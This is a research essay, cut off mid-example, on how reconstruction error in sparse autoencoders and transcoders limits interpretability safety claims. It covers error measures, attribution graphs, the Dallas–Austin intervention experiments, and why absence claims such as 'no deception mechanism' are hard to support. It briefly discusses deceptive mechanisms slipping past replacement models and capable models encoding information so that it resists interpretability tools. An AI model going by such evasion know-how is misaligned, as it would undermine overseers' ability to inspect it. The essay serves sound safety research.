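# How much reconstruction error different interpretability safety claims can tolerate

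## Replacement models and how their error is measured

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. In much of the recent work on language models, researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate the activity inside the original model, and then study the imitation. This second network is called a replacement model. Its imitation is never perfect, and the difference between the original's internal activity and the replacement's copy of it is called the reconstruction error.

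A developer might want to use a replacement model to show that the original model refuses a request because it has recognised the request as dangerous, or that it contains no mechanism for deceiving its users. Both claims are about the original model, but much of the evidence comes from the replacement. Whether that evidence is good enough depends partly on the size of the replacement's error, which researchers measure in several ways that often give different results.

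A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, it carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. Activations are the values of these internal quantities on a particular input.

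The MLP's neurons, the intermediate numbers it computes, are hard to use as units of study because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Replacement models are meant to undo this spreading.

### From sparse autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

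The simplest design is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector x, computes the strengths z of a large number of features, and rebuilds the vector from them:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

x = x̂ + e

Here σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes when it is active. The last line, "activation = reconstruction + error", holds by definition because e is the part of the activation that the features don't reconstruct. Training reduces the squared length of e and also limits how many features are active at once. These aims conflict because using more active features reduces the error but gives a person more to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the variants, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k strongest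 features on each input. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.

An SAE describes the activity at one point in the network, while a transcoder approximates a computation, predicting an MLP's output from its input. Like an SAE, it uses a wide layer of features, few of which are active. Because the transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, researchers can express the effect of one feature on a later one as a sum, which makes it much easier to trace chains of influence. Whether transcoders also reconstruct better than SAEs is unsettled. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, contrasts two results from 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2-small and two Pythia models, while the Gemma Scope release found them strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

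The design behind most of the figures below is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used at Anthropic to build replacement models. A CLT feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the output of the original MLP there, then

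a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

and training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and y(ℓ), added up over layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The cross-layer connections are meant to shorten the path through the features. Models often amplify the same concept over many layers, and separate transcoders for each layer have to represent every step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model does build up the concept step by step, the CLT has the wrong causal structure, however well it predicts the activations.

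Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this complaint more generally in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Transcoders fit functions of a different form from those in the original network, so it is hard to relate a transcoder's account of the computation to the parameters that perform it. Their alternative splits the weight matrices themselves into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They have applied it to a tiny four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Most of the evidence on safety-relevant behaviour still comes from SAEs and transcoders.

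### The fidelity measures

The most common measure is the unexplained share, which papers also call the fraction of variance unexplained or, more loosely, normalized error:

unexplained share = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is an average over inputs and x̄ is the mean activation. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the replacement does no better than always predicting the mean activation. Errors above 1 also occur.

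The unexplained share of variance is on a different scale from the ratio of error length to activation length. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports figures of both kinds for the replacement layers of a chess model: the average length of the error was below 0.3 of the average length of the activation in every module, and explained variance was above 0.6, which leaves less than 0.4 unexplained. Suppose that every activation has length 10 and every error has length 3, so the length ratio is 0.3. The squared error is 9, and the squared activation length is 100. If three quarters of that squared length comes from a constant offset that all inputs share, the variance is only 25, and the unexplained share is 9/25, or 0.36. Without the offset, the unexplained share would be 0.09. Comparing error figures across papers therefore requires checking the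 denominator each one uses.

Even with the denominator fixed, a replacement can have a low unexplained share and still fail badly on rare inputs, because the share is an average. The share also counts errors in every direction equally, whether or not later layers use that direction. When the replacement covers only the MLPs, the share does not cover how attention heads compute their attention patterns. Nor does it determine which features the replacement learns. Barez and colleagues note that autoencoders with the same architecture and data but different random seeds often have fewer than half of their features in common.

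A replacement model can reduce its error by using more active features per token, a number called L0. An error figure means little without L0, because keeping every neuron of the original MLP would bring the error to zero. L0 does not measure whether the features' labels are accurate, however, and eighty active features with accurate labels are a better explanation than twenty with misleading ones.

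For the other measures, researchers replace the original model's activations with the reconstructions, run the network to the end and compare its predictions with the original's. Next-token agreement is the share of prompts on which the replacement and the original have the same most likely next token. It is easy to understand but rather crude. If the original gives one token a probability of 0.35 and another 0.33, a tiny change can reverse their order and count as a failure, while a replacement that cuts the top token from 0.95 to 0.40 can still count as a success. Many papers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two full probability distributions and is zero only if they are identical.

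Added prediction loss compares both models with real text instead of with each other. A model's prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the added loss is the replacement's loss minus the original's. For safety purposes, the weakness is again that an average can hide rare failures. If a behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and the replacement misses it so completely that its loss on those tokens is 5 units higher than the original's, this adds only 0.00005 to the average, too little to notice. Mistakes can also cancel, since a replacement may do worse than the original on some tokens and better on others.

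Pretraining compute recovered puts the added loss on a more natural scale. Researchers find the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the replacement, and report the compute used up to then as a share of the total. Loss falls very slowly with compute, so this measure usefully shows that a small-looking increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a replacement whose loss is 5 percent higher has recovered about 38 percent of the compute, and one whose loss is 12 percent higher has recovered about a tenth. But a replacement with the loss of a half-trained model need not have that model's abilities or make its mistakes, and the measure misses any difference that the loss itself misses.

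### What the reported figures show

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent averaged over layers, and 88 features active per token. The CLT for Haiku, the more capable model, was worse on both measures despite having 30 million features, with an error of 21.7 percent and 235 features active per token.

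When run from start to finish, the 18-layer replacement matched the original model's next token on 50 percent of prompts. This is surprisingly low given an error of 11.5 percent, partly because of how the prompts were chosen. They were short passages sampled at random from a public dataset, and to filter out uninteresting cases, they were kept only if the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. A disturbance most easily changes the answer in such cases, so the 50 percent figure is best read as a result for moderately hard predictions. If, say, half of all tokens were easy ones with 98 percent agreement and the rest behaved like the test set, overall agreement would be 74 percent.

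*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It compares replacement and original on 50 prompts for each stage of its memory task, and for a model with 0.6 billion parameters the two agree on 98.7 percent of tokens. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ from Anthropic's, so the gap between 50 and 98.7 percent cannot be attributed to a year's progress or any other single cause. The paper uses the high figure to rule out poor decomposition as the reason it found no circuit of a certain kind in the small model. That inference seems too quick, because the replacement could reach the same top token by a different route.

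Other figures from 2026 fall in or near the range that Anthropic reported. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applied CLTs to image-recognition models and typically left 5 to 11 percent of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders and compared the pictures. Composition, object placement and style were preserved, and the errors were mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Whether the replacement is faithful enough depends on whether the question is about composition or about small objects.

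The clearest evidence that a replacement can do better on one measure and worse on the other comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They built a replacement from the original model's own neurons, keeping only the few dozen strongest per layer on each token. On Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, the uncorrected version did very badly, with an unexplained share above 1. After they trained a single linear correction on each layer's output, the KL divergence from the original fell below that of the transcoders, but the unexplained share was still substantially higher than theirs. Adding more correction terms lowered the unexplained share but barely changed the KL divergence. The pattern held across several model families.

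Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their corrections partly on KL divergence itself but took the transcoders mostly as others had released them, so the result does not settle which of the two is the better replacement. However, the replacement with more reconstruction error had output closer to the original model's, so no formula can convert one measure into the other. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

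A little algebra shows why this can happen. Let g be the gradient of some output with respect to an activation, that is, the direction in which a small change to the activation moves that output most. To a first approximation, an error e changes the output by

g · e = ‖g‖ ‖e‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two. The unexplained share depends on ‖e‖ and ignores θ. The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√2560, or 0.02, with any given g. An error that happens to line up with g therefore does about fifty times as much to that output as a random error of the same length. Real reconstruction errors are not random, since they consist of whatever the features failed to capture, and their effect can fall anywhere between these cases.

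A fidelity figure also depends on how researchers run the replacement model. They train each layer's reconstruction on the original model's activations, but when they run the whole replacement, errors in earlier layers change the inputs to later ones. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and errors can compound. Researchers can train for the final output rather than for each layer's activations, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained this way were less robust than their own method when the evaluation ran the replacement differently from the training.

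### Attribution graphs, error nodes and the local replacement model

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is poorly suited to explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record the error e at every layer and token position, and add these errors back to the reconstructions as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors used to normalize activations at their values from the original run. Every activation and output of the local replacement model then matches the original exactly.

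Arithmetic guarantees the match, because x̂ + e equals x whatever the features are. A transcoder full of meaningless features would also achieve it, with a larger e, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The informative test is to change something inside both models and see how closely the effects match. They use this to measure mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. They note that a CLT with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function, and fail on inputs unlike that data.

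From the local replacement model they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what on that one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and the errors. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the linear connection between the two on that prompt. Because of the freezing, the total input to any feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The cost is that the graph shows information passing from one token to another without showing why the attention heads moved it.

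An error node represents the activity at one layer and position that the replacement model failed to reproduce. It has outgoing edges because that activity affects later features and the output. It has no incoming edges, so tracing a cause backwards stops there, and nobody can label it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, in circuits built from SAEs, removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

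Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average fraction of a node's input that comes from features or input tokens rather than errors, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter, because it is the fraction of influence from input to output that travels along paths with no error nodes. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found similar completeness scores for a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and per-layer transcoders (0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

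These scores do not closely follow the unexplained share either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared several autoencoders on 300 conversations, including a standard per-token one and a nested one. The nested autoencoder had a slightly larger normalized error (0.167 against 0.162) but scored higher on both completeness and replacement at every conversation length tested.

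## What it means for a claim to tolerate error

Some safety claims can tolerate more reconstruction error than others. A replacement model that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained may be accurate enough to help show that the original model recognised a request as dangerous, but one that leaves only 1% unexplained may still be too inaccurate to show that the original has no mechanism for deceiving users.

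### Compatible originals

A replacement model and its error figure do not single out one original. Many networks could have activations of the form x = x̂ + e, with the same reconstruction x̂ and errors of the same average size, and they could use the missing part e for quite different things. Call these networks the compatible originals. The evidence supports a claim if the claim is true of every one of them:

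R and u support P if P(M) holds for every M in C(R, u)

Here P is the claim, R is the replacement model, u is the share of the original that R leaves unexplained, and C(R, u) is the set of originals compatible with R and u. The claim's error tolerance is the largest u at which the condition still holds. This tolerance often depends on how the error is distributed, such as whether it lies mostly in a few directions. When it does, a tolerance figure means little unless the assumed distribution is stated.

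We treat the error e as unknown because an error figure gives only its average size. Researchers can compute e exactly on any input, since they have the original model, but the vector alone doesn't show what later layers do with it. Further measurements on the original model shrink the set of compatible networks. In an intervention, researchers change an internal quantity of the original model and observe what follows, which rules out every network that would have responded differently.

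This standard is strict. A weaker one would require the claim to be true of most compatible originals, weighted by how plausible they are. That is closer to how people reason about other complicated systems, but it requires knowing which errors are plausible, and the unexplained share doesn't provide that information. Safety gives a further reason to consider the worst case. Barez and colleagues point out that once developers deploy or publish interpretability tools, capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist them, for instance by distributing a computation over many components. The missing part would then not be missing by accident, so it would be a mistake to assume it was typical.

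### "There is", "there is none" and "these are all"

Most safety claims that people make with replacement models have one of three logical forms. Let K(m) mean that m is a mechanism of a given kind, such as one that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

- Presence claim: there is an m in the original model such that K(m).
- Absence claim: there is no m in the original model such that K(m).
- Completeness claim: every m in the original model that contributes to behaviour B is one of m₁, …, mₙ.

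An absence claim is the denial of a presence claim, so a single confirmed mechanism establishes the presence claim and refutes the absence claim. A completeness claim is an absence claim about every mechanism not on the list. It is usually harder to support than an ordinary absence claim, because someone looking for a deceptive mechanism has some idea of what to look for, while a completeness claim rules out further mechanisms of any kind. A completeness claim can also cover the whole model rather than one behaviour.

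Researchers often rely on completeness without claiming it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists several examples. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders tend to assume that the autoencoder captures all the causally relevant features, and those who copy activations from one run of a model into another tend to assume that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. One of the paper's examples is a 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues intervened on ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small to explain how it picks the right name to complete a sentence. They did not state that their circuit included every pathway. One can claim that those heads take part in the behaviour without assuming this, but one would have to assume it to predict that the behaviour would disappear without them.

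### What fits inside a 10 percent error

Suppose an activation vector has 1,000 dimensions, a length of 100 on every input, and a mean of zero. Its variance is then its squared length, 10,000. If the replacement model leaves 10 percent of this variance unexplained, the squared error is 1,000 on average, and the typical length of the error is √1,000, or about 31.6.

The error on each input is a vector, and its direction may vary across inputs. If it has no preferred direction, its typical size along any given direction is only 1 unit, because the squared error of 1,000 is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. If it always points the same way, its full length of 31.6 units lies along that direction, and the reconstruction is perfect in the other 999 dimensions.

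Suppose a mechanism writes 5 units along a direction of its own on every token. It accounts for 25 of the 10,000 units of variance, or 0.25 percent. If the replacement has an error of 10 percent, it could be missing forty such mechanisms with orthogonal directions (at right angles to one another), since 40 × 25 = 1,000. From the size of the error alone, researchers can be sure that the replacement captures at least part of this mechanism only if the unexplained share is below 0.25 percent. Both of Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders have unexplained shares far above that limit.

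For a mechanism that writes w units on a fraction p of tokens, in an activation with variance V, the condition is

u < p w² / V

A mechanism that writes its 5 units on only one token in a hundred therefore lowers the limit from 0.25 percent to 0.0025 percent.

If researchers knew that the error had no preferred direction, they could rule out a missing mechanism that wrote 5 units on every token. Such a mechanism would make the typical error along its direction at least 5, when an even spread would make it 1, so the claim that no such mechanism was missing would tolerate the full 10 percent error. A mechanism that wrote 5 units on fewer than one token in 25 could still be missing, because it would add less than 1 to the average squared error along its direction, which is within what an even spread allows. Real reconstruction errors have structure, so researchers cannot assume an even spread.

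An unexplained share below the limit would not be enough to find the mechanism either. It would guarantee that x̂ contains some of the 5 units, but that part could be split among several features that people have labelled as something else.

There is good evidence against using variance to measure importance, so a mechanism with 0.25 percent of the variance may still matter. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two separate features, one linear in the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network made no mistakes on new inputs with either feature, and its final layer read both in the same way. In the layer before the final one, however, the linear feature took up over 50 percent of the variance and the nonlinear one only around 5 percent. A replacement model that left 10 percent of the variance unexplained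 could drop the nonlinear feature completely, and with it half of what the network had learned to do.

Features that a network learned earlier took up more variance, and teaching it the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features that were more common in the data also took up more variance. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the architecture behind language models. If a language model had a mechanism for deceiving its users, the mechanism would plausibly be complicated, rarely active and late to develop, all of which would tend to reduce its share of the variance.

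### Presence claims fail the same test

Presence claims do no better on this arithmetic. Suppose that the reconstruction contains 5 units along a direction v, from a feature labelled "dangerous request", and a researcher concludes that the original model has recognised the danger. The original's value along v is

x · v = x̂ · v + e · v = 5 + e · v

An error of length 31.6 can easily have a component of −5 along v, in which case the original has no component along v. This is possible whenever the unexplained share is at least 0.25 percent, the same limit as for the absence claim. If the size of the error were the only evidence, the claim that such a mechanism exists would tolerate no more error than the claim that it doesn't.

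A small error does not make the reading safe either, since it does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Trained on random inputs, a transcoder recovered this almost exactly. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs copies of a single vector, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds to that vector and outputs it in one go. The sparsity penalty favours this solution, since one active feature does the work of three. On that input the output is also correct, so the extra feature need not cause any reconstruction error. But the original network treats the repeated vector like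 any other, and a researcher who read the transcoder's features would report a memorised input that the original had never memorised.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true computation is known. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite the model's multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits and still match its behaviour. Anyone who takes the result at face value will wrongly claim that a direct route exists and miss the real intermediate steps.

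The steps can diverge only so far. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same list in very different ways, but as Olah notes, if their memory also has to match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. A transcoder that has to predict the original's activity after each layer is similarly constrained. The constraint is looser for a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can skip layers. Tightening the constraint seems to help, since the memorising feature went away when Olah also penalised differences in how the transcoder and the original respond to small changes in the input. He presents all of this as preliminary.

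A proven upper bound on how much the internal computations can differ at a given level of reconstruction error would settle the matter. Barez and colleagues list such a bound as a promising direction for future work.

### Why a found candidate can survive

Presence claims tolerate reconstruction error because researchers can test a specific candidate in the original model. A researcher who has found the "dangerous request" feature has a particular direction v and a prediction about what it does. She can measure x · v. She can also remove that component and see whether the model stops refusing, or add it on a harmless request and see whether the model starts refusing. None of these tests requires x̂. Reconstruction error affected her chances of finding the candidate, but once she has it, the tests exclude the compatible originals in which v is empty or has no effect.

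Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs built from the cross-layer transcoder that left 21.7 percent unexplained. They treat the graphs as hypotheses, test them by intervening in the original model, and describe the results as "existence proofs" that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They do not guarantee that these mechanisms operate beyond the examples they studied.

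Some interventions depend on the replacement more than they appear to. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the activations up to a chosen layer at fixed values, so any direct effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. Only what happens after that layer can contradict the graph, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

A successful intervention can also mislead for reasons unrelated to reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recounts a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. As an illustration, suppose direction a tracks some concept but no later layer uses it, while later layers do use an orthogonal direction b, whose value is normally zero. A researcher proposes the direction halfway between them, v = (a + b)/√2. On one input the activation is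 10 units along a, so its value along v is 7.07. On another it is −10 along a, so its value along v is −7.07. To copy the second value along v into the first run, she subtracts 14.14 v, which is 10 units of a and 10 units of b. The activation now has −10 units along b, and later layers respond to that, so the answer changes through a route that the model never uses on its own.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model doesn't use a mechanism when it does. If the model has two routes to the same answer, removing either one may change nothing. The survey concludes that such results hold only for the interventions and contexts that researchers have tested. This is a weakness, but further tests can expose these mistakes because they concern a known candidate. In Makelov's case, someone who thought to split v into its parts could check whether b ever varies in ordinary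 use.

A search that finds nothing can't be tested in this way, because it leaves no direction to measure or component to remove. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers who find no deception circuit in the replacement model can conclude only that they did not find one there. Lindsey and colleagues allow slightly more, writing that if their present methods found no problems, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) could probably treat this as grounds for only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

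How modest depends on d, the chance that the search would have found the mechanism if it were there. With a prior probability of 20 percent that the mechanism exists, and assuming no false alarms, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

0.2 (1 − d) / [0.2 (1 − d) + 0.8]

This is about 16 percent if d is 25 percent, and about 1 percent if d is 95 percent. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction isn't a detection rate, but it doesn't suggest a high one. Reducing the reconstruction error presumably raises d, but no formula gives d from the unexplained share.

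Lindsey and colleagues accept that once someone has a hypothesis, simpler tools may be able to test it, such as a linear probe, which is a classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. They expect that the difficult part will often be thinking of the right hypothesis, especially as models become more capable. On this view, if all confirmation comes from tests in the original model, the replacement model is mainly a tool for finding hypotheses. For a presence claim, its errors lead to missed discoveries and wasted tests, but they need not lead to false conclusions. An absence claim, however, is false if the search missed the thing that the claim says is absent.

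### Claims that do not fit the pattern

Some claims look like presence claims but are as hard to support as absence claims. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates features for possible rhyme words before it begins the second line, and interventions confirm that these features affect the line it writes. This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans its rhymes. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. They say the transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan.

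"The model always plans its rhymes" tolerates much less error than "the model sometimes plans its rhymes". The first claim requires the mechanism to be present in every poem, and in each poem without visible planning features, the search for it was unsuccessful. The evidence does not support "the model plans in half of its poems" either, because the tool found planning in half of them and could have missed it in others.

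Part of this problem is ordinary sampling. Suppose researchers could reliably detect planning in the original model, without using the reconstruction, and found it in all of 300 randomly chosen poems. They could then say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of such poems are exceptions. That would be enough for many purposes, though not for claiming that the model always plans, and it would be little evidence about poems unlike those in the sample. Reconstruction error is a separate problem because it makes the result for each poem unreliable, and a larger sample does not fix this if the tool misses the same rhyme words every time.

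Other negative claims are easy to check. A researcher can test "Direction v is inactive on this prompt" by computing x · v in the original model at each token position. The result would be the same even if the replacement had an unexplained share of 50 percent. But the claim is narrow. If v is the "dangerous request" direction, a value near zero does not show that the model has failed to recognise the danger, because it may represent the danger along another direction. The broader claim that "the model does not represent this concept anywhere" is again about things that nobody has found.

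Researchers can also check an absence claim that covers many possibilities, provided they can list them. Lindsey and colleagues mention that researchers can go through every option automatically for some details of a mechanism, such as the layer or token at which a computation takes place. A model with 18 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens has 360 combinations of layer and position, so 360 experiments can settle the claim that removing v at any one of these places does not change the answer. This claim doesn't cover removing v at several places at once, which may matter if the model has redundant routes, but it does not depend on the reconstruction.

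So grammatical form is only a rough guide to how much error a claim can tolerate. Scope is a better one, because a claim about every input or every possible mechanism usually covers more cases than anyone can list, but the 360 experiments show that broad scope doesn't settle the question either. A claim's tolerance depends on how much of it researchers can check with a list of measurements in the original model. Reconstruction error affects only how they came to think of the part they can check this way. For the rest, they are relying on the replacement model not to have missed anything relevant, which is justified only when the unexplained share is extremely small or when they know a good deal about the structure of the error.

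A developer can therefore make almost any absence claim tolerate more error by restricting it to named directions and prompts, but a safety argument usually needs the unrestricted claim.

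## Claims that a mechanism is present and drives a behaviour

Presence claims differ in strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher who studies the features active on that prompt might claim any of the following:

- A feature labelled "Texas" is active.
- The original model represents Texas at this point.
- The original model uses this representation to arrive at "Austin".
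- This route accounts for most of the model's preference for "Austin".

Each claim is stronger than the one above it and needs a different test. Reconstruction error doesn't affect whether the feature is active, but it can make a claim about shares impossible to settle.

### Active features and their labels

When researchers build an attribution graph, they compute the features from the original model's own activations. Feature i is active if

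w_i · x > θ_i

where x is the residual stream of the original, w_i is the direction to which the feature responds and θ_i is its threshold. Neither the reconstruction nor the error appears in this condition, so the claim that a feature is active tolerates any amount of reconstruction error. (This changes if researchers run the whole replacement from start to finish.)

The feature's label is less certain. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition unusually well by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number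 ending in 9. They expect labels for something as fuzzy as refusal to be much worse.

Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". So the model may still be about to say the word even when one such feature is inactive.

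### Features that match a concept but never respond to it

To show that the original model represents a concept, researchers need evidence that some direction in its activations tracks the concept. In toy networks, where they know the true direction of each concept, they often just compare directions. They count the concept as recovered if the direction that a feature writes has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true one.

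Experiments from 2026 suggest this is too generous. In a badly trained sparse autoencoder, up to 77 percent of the features that passed the 0.90 test never fired when their concept was present. The figure was 9 percent in a well-trained one and 14 percent in a small trial on a production autoencoder.

This can happen because an autoencoder detects a concept with one set of weights and writes it with another. If the original model stores a concept along direction v, a feature may write exactly v even though its detecting weights never bring it to its threshold when the concept is present. The feature's activation z is then zero, so removing its contribution, zv, changes nothing. Adding 5v by hand may still change the model's answer, because later layers respond to v. A researcher who only added the feature would think it detects the concept, and one who only removed it would think v was unimportant.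 In the 2026 experiments, both results occurred together for some pairs of concepts that a network stored in opposite directions along one line, so the features could be used to steer the network but not to monitor it.

Reconstruction error can be low even when a feature fails to track its concept, because other features may reconstruct the same activity. Comparing the feature's activation on inputs with and without the concept tests for this failure directly.

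### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The Dallas prompt is a good example of how a causal claim can hold despite a large error. Lindsey and colleagues studied it with the transcoder that left 21.7 percent unexplained. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote saying a capital. Both groups then contributed to "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", which suggests a memorised shortcut that skips Texas.

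Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they tested the graph in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

They then took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones in their place, the original model answered "Sacramento".

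This is strong evidence mainly because the prediction was specific. If the features were unrelated to the original model's computation, changing them would be an arbitrary disturbance. Even if arbitrary disturbances always made the model name a random state capital, it would name Sacramento only about one time in fifty. The experiment also changed the original model's activations instead of replacing them with the reconstruction, so the activity that the transcoder had failed to reproduce stayed in place. Lindsey and colleagues therefore did not have to explain the missing 21.7 percent to test the part they had found.

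The swap alone doesn't show that the model looks up a capital, because the "California" features came from a prompt whose answer was Sacramento and might promote "Sacramento" directly. The suppression experiments make this explanation less likely by showing that the state and the request for a capital affect the answer separately. Lindsey and colleagues draw a suitably limited conclusion, that the model uses two-step reasoning alongside the shortcut on this prompt.

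Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation. The answer comes from the original model, so a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. In their view, this reduces the dependence on the transcoder but doesn't remove it, because the features being changed still belong to the transcoder.

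Reconstruction error also affects how hard researchers have to push. Suppose the original writes 10 units along the "Texas" direction, and the features reproduce a fraction r of them. The other 10(1 − r) units are in the error. If a researcher multiplies the features by a factor c, the total becomes

10 [rc + (1 − r)]

which is zero only when c = −(1 − r)/r. If the features reproduce 80 percent of the activity, she has to set them to −0.25 times their original value to cancel it. If they reproduce 25 percent, she has to set them to −3 times that value.

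This fits Ameisen and colleagues' finding that setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output meaningfully, so they used negative multiples. When they added features that had been inactive, they often used activations well above the usual level. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly. In the capital experiments, Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to inject features more strongly when the replacement was not a U.S. state.

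A causal claim can therefore tolerate only so much reconstruction error. The less of the mechanism the features capture, the further researchers have to push the model from its normal operation to produce an effect, and an effect that requires an extreme push is weak evidence about what the model ordinarily does. Ameisen and colleagues also change whole groups of features at once and usually report the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to obtain. I would trust these experiments to show that the "Texas" features as a group help produce "Austin", but not to show what each feature contributes.

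Controls can rule out some simpler explanations. In a study of rhyming, Lindsey and colleagues injected the planned words "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In the poem studied most closely, steering towards "green" worked only at the line break, where the model normally plans its rhyme. If the feature simply made the model more likely to say "green" wherever it was added, steering at later words should have worked too.

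Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs by removing every feature in turn on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, although predictions get much worse over many layers.

### The right output by the wrong steps

An intervention can change the model's behaviour even if the replacement model misrepresents the steps the original takes. In Olah's toy model, for example, the transcoder memorised an input that the original network treated like any other.

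The original computes absolute values. The repeated input is p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned a feature of the form

y += p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

On the input p, the product p · x is 3. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs (1, 1, 1) in the first three positions, as the original does. The transcoder's ordinary features for these three positions had rotated so that they did not activate on p.

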